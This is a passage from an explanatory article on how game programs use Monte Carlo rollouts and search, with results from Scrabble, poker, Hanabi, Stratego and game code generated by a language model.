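| Azul | −97 | +20 | −13 | −18 |
| Backgammon | −94 | −10 | −7 | 0 |
| Can't Stop | −7 | +1 | −4 | −2 |
| EinStein würfelt nicht! | −10 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Kingdomino | −23 | −6 | +3 | +1 |
| Kingdomino, larger board | −78 | −1 | −6 | −2 |
| Martian Dice | −40 | −2 | +1 | −6 |
| Shogun | −97 | −62 | −26 | +7 |
| Average | −55.7 | −7.2 | −6.0 | −2.7 |

The margins for single games are about 4 points or less. Expectiminimax scores −6 against itself because only the opponent could evaluate several positions at once on its graphics processor. The researchers switched this feature off for all the tested programs because MCTS can't easily use it.

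Replacing random rollouts with a learned evaluation gained an average of 48 points, far more than any change of search did. In backgammon, random rollouts won about 3 matches in 100, while the learned evaluation won 45. Random rollouts remained weak in backgammon even with more time, scoring −95 with one second per move, but in ordinary Kingdomino, ten times as much time raised their score from −71 to −23.

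Can't Stop is the main exception. Players roll four dice to advance along columns, and after each roll decide whether to stop or risk losing the turn's progress. Random rollouts scored only −7 in this game, but every method in the study scored between −7 and +7. Either luck decides most of the matches or all the programs play about equally well, so the result is weak evidence for random rollouts.

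The differences between the other searches are less clear. MCTS with a learned evaluation did about as well overall as expectiminimax, and would have been slightly ahead without Shogun. Its score depended heavily on the constant c. With the same c for every game, the average ranged from −29 at c = 2√2 to −9 at c = √2/32, which is far smaller than the theoretical value of c. The unbounded search has no such constant. Its average rose to +6.8 when it also kept track of positions it had solved completely, but the same addition made almost no difference to MCTS.

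However, the networks may have favoured the researchers' own method, because they were trained on games and values produced by a close relative of the unbounded search, and MCTS had to use them unchanged. Networks trained with MCTS might have suited it better, and might also have supplied the move probabilities that AlphaGo Zero's search relied on.

The study did not test rollouts with a trained base player, which had made a large difference in Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon experiments. The score of −94 is therefore very weak evidence of how well rollouts with such a player would have done.

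## Where do game programs still use rollouts?

Random rollouts fell out of use in Go, but other kinds of rollout are still used. Backgammon players use them to analyse positions, and bridge programs solve sampled deals. Most of the other games where programs use rollouts have hidden information, as in bridge. The program samples the hidden information, then usually plays on with a policy much better than random.

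### Scrabble

In Scrabble, players draw seven lettered tiles from a bag and form words on a shared board. They can't see each other's tiles. The highest-scoring word isn't always the best play, because it may open a valuable square for the opponent or leave the player with letters that are hard to use.

Brian Sheppard's Scrabble program Maven chose words using truncated rollouts, simulations that lasted only two to four turns. *Scrabble*, a University of Alberta page, describes how Maven listed candidate words, simulated each one a set number of times, and chose the one with the highest average.

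Suppose one word in Scrabble scores 34 points and another scores 28. The first gives the opponent an extra 20 points whenever they hold a suitable letter, which happens 40% of the time. The opponent gains 8 extra points on average, so the second word is better by 2. A trial of two turns is long enough to show this, because points add up from turn to turn.

Hidden tiles in Scrabble also cause less trouble than hidden cards in bridge or poker. Billings (2006) argues in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* that the hidden tiles are not critical to strategy, so a rough estimate of the opponent's tiles is good enough.

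In 1998 Maven beat Adam Logan, one of the world's top Scrabble players. In *World-championship-caliber Scrabble*, Sheppard (2002) presents Maven as the first program to show against human opponents that computers had overtaken the strongest players. One match against one player couldn't establish that by itself. Maven didn't use simulation in the endgame, when the bag is empty and each player can work out the other's tiles.

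### Simulated poker hands

In Texas Hold'em, each player has two private cards and shares five others, which the dealer reveals in stages between betting rounds. On each turn, a player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the current bet) or raise it. The University of Alberta's program Loki played the "limit" version, in which bet sizes are fixed. Its results are measured in small bets, the bet size in the first two rounds.

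In *Using Probabilistic Knowledge and Simulation to Play Poker*, Billings, Peña and colleagues (1999) added simulation to Loki-2, an improved version of Loki. For each opponent, the program kept a table with a weight for every possible pair of private cards (1,081 pairs once three shared cards were visible) and updated the weights after every action. For example, if a pair of aces had a weight of 0.7, and the program expected a player with aces to raise 80% of the time and call 20%, a call would reduce the weight to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14.

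To decide what to do, Loki-2 ran 500 trials:

1. It gave each opponent two cards, choosing likely pairs more often.
2. It played the hand to the end twice, once after calling and once after raising. Handwritten betting rules supplied the probability of each later action, for Loki-2 and its opponents alike.
3. It averaged the money won or lost after each choice. Folding counted as zero, because a player who folds has nothing more to win or lose.

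The action with the highest average won. With 100 trials the results varied too much, while 2,000 seldom changed the assessment much.

Billings and colleagues tested this by playing two copies of the new program against eight of the old one. They dealt each set of cards ten times and rotated the seats, so that every player held every hand. Simulation gained at least about 0.05 small bets per hand, which they considered a large improvement. The program also began to "check-raise" (decline to bet, then raise after an opponent bets), which the betting rules couldn't produce on their own. But all ten players were versions of Loki, so the opponents behaved much as the trials assumed.

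### Why a best answer can be exploited

Billings later described the simulations as highly volatile. Slightly overestimating how often opponents would fold to a later bet could lead the program to choose a raise every time, and often did.

A bluff on the last round shows how this happens. Suppose the pot contains 4 bets, and the program has a worthless hand but can bet 1 more. If the opponent folds with probability f, the bluff gains

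4f − (1 − f) = 5f − 1

on average, so it breaks even at f = 20%. A program that estimates f at 22% expects to gain 0.10 bets and will bluff with every such hand. If the true figure is 18%, it loses 0.10 each time. Once the opponent notices and stops folding, it loses a whole bet each time.

More trials don't help, because the error comes from the program's assumptions about the opponent. GIB's bid of seven diamonds had a similar cause. Errors also compound over a trial. If each of six consecutive actions is 10% too likely, the whole sequence is 77% too likely.

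An equilibrium strategy avoids the problem by mixing its actions. Assume that the bettor always has either the winning hand or nothing. The opponent pays 1 bet to call and wins 5 if the bet is a bluff. If one-sixth of the bets are bluffs, calling gains

(1/6) × 5 − (5/6) × 1 = 0

which is the same as folding. The opponent then can't profit by calling more often or less often. A rollout that simply takes the highest average never produces this mixture, because it always picks one action.

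This safety limits how much a program can win. Billings also ran tournaments for programs that played rock-paper-scissors. A program that chose at random could only break even, and it consistently finished in the middle of the table, while the best programs won by predicting their opponents. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm caution that a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone generally becomes exploitable too, because the opponent can change strategy at any moment.

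The Alberta group turned to equilibrium methods for two-player Hold'em. The full game has more than 10¹⁸ positions, so they grouped hands of similar strength and simplified the betting until the game tree was more than ten billion times smaller. They solved this smaller game by linear programming. The resulting programs beat all earlier ones, but their strategies only approximated an equilibrium. After studying one program for thousands of games, Billings could beat it at more than ten times the rate of any other human opponent.

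Billings also replaced the sampled trials with a search that covered every future sequence of bets once and weighted each by its estimated probability. This removed the sampling error, and his group largely abandoned simulation.

### What Pluribus kept

Later poker programs combined an approximate equilibrium with search during play, so their designers had to decide where the search should stop. In Go or backgammon, a program can stop at any position and estimate its value. But Brown, Sandholm and Amos point out in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* that positions in games with hidden information don't have well-defined values.

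Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors in turn, and the second can't see the first player's choice. At equilibrium, rock, paper and scissors are all worth 0 to the first player. A search that stops after the first choice and records these values will rate always playing rock no worse than any other strategy, even though an opponent who expects rock will play paper every time.

Where the search stops, Brown and colleagues let the opponent choose among several strategies for the rest of the game. In rock-paper-scissors, if these include "always paper", always playing rock loses, so the program has to mix its choices.

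Pluribus used this idea to beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. It worked out a complete strategy in advance, called the blueprint, and then improved on it by searching a few moves ahead. Beyond that point, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, each simulated player could follow the blueprint or one of three versions of it, biased towards folding, calling or raising. (Carnegie Mellon University says there were five strategies, not four.) *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes this last stage as Monte Carlo rollouts under a small number of blueprint policies.

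Pluribus used rollouts only to estimate the value of positions at the edge of its search, and it never assumed that opponents would play in one fixed way. Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* acknowledges that Pluribus's algorithms aren't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players. The evidence for Pluribus's strength therefore comes from its results.

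### Hanabi, where the other players can be trusted

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which each player sees every hand except their own. The players try to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can give each other a limited number of hints.

Since all the players are on the same side, they can agree beforehand on a policy. The assumption that failed in poker, that others will play as they do in the trials, can then be made true. Lerer and colleagues used this in a method called SPARTA. In its simplest form, only one player searches:

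1. The searching player lists every hand it could be holding. Whenever a partner acts, it removes the hands that would have led that partner to act differently under the agreed policy.
2. It draws a hand from the list and tries each possible action.
3. Everyone, including the searching player, follows the agreed policy until the game ends.
4. It averages the final scores and picks the best action.

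The players inside these trials use only the cards they could actually see, which avoids the strategy fusion of double-dummy sampling.

After at least 100 trials of each action, SPARTA stopped testing any action that fell two standard deviations behind the best. It also kept to the agreed action unless another scored at least 0.05 points higher. These rules reduced the number of trials by a factor of ten.

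The table gives average scores, with the percentage of perfect games in brackets. SmartBot is a handwritten program, and SAD is a trained neural network.

| Players | Agreed policy | No search | One player searches | Both players search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| 2 | SAD | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |
| 3 | SAD | 23.99 (50.4%) | 24.61 (74.5%) | – |
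| 4 | SAD | 23.81 (41.5%) | 24.49 (64.2%) | – |
| 5 | SAD | 23.01 (13.9%) | 23.91 (32.9%) | – |

With two players, SAD fell an average of 0.92 points short of a perfect score. When one player used search, the shortfall dropped to 0.47. The standard errors are 0.02 or less, so chance can't explain the gains.

If two players searched independently, each would wrongly assume that the other was following the agreed policy and draw false conclusions from the other's actions. Lerer and colleagues found that this worked badly. In their solution, every player repeats the others' searches exactly, using the same random numbers. But a player's partner doesn't know which hand that player can see, so the search has to cover every possibility, up to about ten million. The players therefore search only when the number of possibilities is below an agreed limit, and sometimes wait for later hints to reduce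 that number.

With SmartBot and a limit of 10,000, the players could search on 86% of turns instead of 50%. This took about 1,000 times as many trials as when one player searched, and processor time per game rose from two hours to 90. The score rose from 24.21 to 24.48.

### SPARTA's guarantee

Like backgammon rollouts with exact averages, SPARTA can't make the base player worse, provided the others behave as the trials assume. Lerer and colleagues also allow for sampling error:

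score with search − score without search ≥ −2TΔA / √N

Here T is the maximum length of the game, Δ is the range of possible scores, A is the number of actions and N is the number of trials per decision. The proof also requires everyone to know the agreed policy and who is searching.

The guarantee is extremely loose for a practical number of trials. For a game of 60 turns with 20 possible actions and scores from 0 to 25, the formula with N = 10,000 allows a loss of 2 × 60 × 25 × 20 / 100 = 600 points, although the largest possible loss is 25. Lowering the limit to half a point would take about 14 billion trials per decision. The case for using SPARTA in practice therefore depends on its measured gains.

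The assumption about partners is also much less safe with strangers. Lerer and colleagues leave the question of imperfectly predicted partners to future work.

SPARTA took about four seconds per move when one player searched, but planning one move for each of two players would mean comparing about 20²⁰ joint policies. Later methods addressed the amount of computation that search required. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) replaced the exact list of possible hands with a trained model. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) adjusted the policy during the game instead of only choosing the next action.

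### Stratego, with trials of forty moves

In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can't identify an opposing piece until it fights. More than 10³³ arrangements are possible, far too many for SPARTA's method of listing every possibility. In 2022 DeepMind judged that game-tree search would not scale to Stratego, and its program DeepNash did not use it.

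Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) brought search back with a program called Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It learned from games against itself, using one network to choose moves and estimate results and another to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, it samples likely arrangements of those pieces and tries each candidate move. The first network then plays both sides for a total of 40 moves and estimates the result from the resulting position. These are truncated rollouts much like those of Tesauro and Galperin, except that they sample hidden pieces instead of dice rolls.

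In 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer could study the program's style between games, but the program couldn't adapt to his. If the two were equally strong, the program would win at least 15 of 16 games that weren't drawn less than once in 3,000 series.

Ataraxos doesn't simply play the move with the highest average. Leaving out a small correction towards random play, it chooses move a with a probability proportional to

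p(a) × exp(Q(a) / 0.02)

where p(a) is the network's original probability and Q(a) is the average from the trials. Suppose the network would play A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the trials rate B higher by 0.01. The factor for B is then e^0.5, or 1.65 times the one for A, so the probability of B rises to 52%. If B is ahead by 0.10, it rises to 99%.

The researchers measured how much each part of the search contributed. "Moves" in the table means moves by either side.

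| Search | Elo rating | Seconds per move on one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| None, network alone | 2,095 | 0.004 |
| 200 trials of 10 moves | 2,169 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 trials of 10 moves | 2,189 | 0.46 |
| 200 trials of 40 moves | 2,189 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 trials of 40 moves (used against Niemeijer) | 2,218 | 1.26 |
| The same, guessing pieces as if the opponent moved at random | 2,148 | 1.07 |
| The same, without the pull towards the network's own choices | 1,733 | 1.26 |

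The full search gained 123 points over the network alone, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of games against it. Most of the 95% margins of error are between 15 and 45 points, so the differences between the four ordinary settings are less certain than the gain from searching.

Without the pull towards the network's own choices, the program played 362 points worse with search than without it. According to Sokota and colleagues, the search then exploited peculiarities of the network that other opponents don't share. This is the same failure as the poker bluff, in a program with much better training and far more computation. SPARTA's threshold of 0.05 points also discourages changes of policy, but it can be much simpler because the partners actually follow the policy that the trials assume.

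In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per side, the network without search beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. Counting a draw as half a win, its score rose from 55% to 67%. The standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so these two series alone don't show that search helped. The evidence is stronger in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game for three players, where the network with search beat the network alone by an average of 0.107 points over 10,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.012.

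The same general method averaged 24.65, 24.86, 24.85 and 24.41 points in Hanabi with two, three, four and five players. Sokota and colleagues describe all four as the best results so far. But *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists higher scores of 24.96 and 24.94 for four and five players, which SPARTA achieved when combined with a handwritten system of coded hints. So the best scores for those versions still seem to come from ordinary full-length rollouts with a very good agreed policy.

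### Rules written by a language model

A newly invented game has no trained network. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a written description of a game's rules and records of five plays of the game. The model wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, carries them out and scores the result. The researchers tested the program against the records and sent any errors back to the model to correct.

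Monte-Carlo tree search then played the game using this code. It ran 1,000 simulations per move and usually valued each new position by averaging the results of ten random rollouts, so one decision could take up to 10,000 rollouts. The model could also write an evaluation function to replace the rollouts. The reported matches use an evaluation function in two of the ten games: a larger form of noughts and crosses and a bargaining game. In the other eight, such functions made no noticeable difference, so those results depend on random rollouts.

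The system matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten games. In the five games without hidden information, including backgammon, the system also played about as well as the same search did with the correct rules.

These opponents were weak compared with specialised programs, such as the trained backgammon networks that easily beat random rollouts in Cohen-Solal and Cazenave's tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost some games because it failed to give a valid move in time. The results show that random rollouts are useful in a new game with no trained player, but they don't show that rollouts play it well.

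Rollouts based on generated code have another source of systematic error, because the code's version of the rules may be wrong. For gin rummy, the code predicted only about three-quarters of the test positions correctly, even after 500 calls to the model. In games with hidden cards, the model also writes the function that samples those cards. The tests check that a sampled hand is possible, but not that the function deals each hand with the right probability.

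Even code that passes every test may be unsuitable for play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) shows that accuracy on randomly played games doesn't guarantee suitability, because those games may never involve a rare but important rule. Suppose a rule matters on one move in 1,000. Five random games of 40 moves each would miss it about 82% of the time. If the code has that rule wrong, a search might favor positions where the rule matters, if the mistake makes them look attractive.

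*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same approach with smaller language models. Tree search can use the generated code immediately, without training, but this still assumes that the code has the rules right.

### When rollouts are worth using

Sheppard (2006), in *Efficient Control of Selective Simulations*, lists three features of the games where this kind of simulation had proved useful: chance, hidden information and a large number of possible moves. All three make an exact search require a lot of computation, but they don't ensure that the trials will be accurate or quick enough to be practical.

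The simulator has to be fast and correct. A large part of the work on Ataraxos went into speed. Its developers wrote their own Stratego simulator for graphics processors, aiming for about ten million board updates per second. When the simulator's code is generated, correctness is harder to achieve than speed.

The trials also need a reasonably good base player. Maven, SPARTA and Ataraxos all started with one, while programs for newly invented games fall back on random rollouts when they don't have one. In competitive games with hidden information, even a strong base player isn't enough if the search relies too heavily on that player's predictions.

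Rollouts are most useful when no fast evaluation is accurate enough. AlphaGo Zero's network made them unnecessary in Go. Ataraxos also has an evaluation network, but it makes better decisions when it simulates 40 more moves before using the network.

Programs for some hidden-information games no longer need rollouts during play. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes a program that trains on one of the fastest simulators of any game. During play, the trained policy chooses moves directly. The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings over two months and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.
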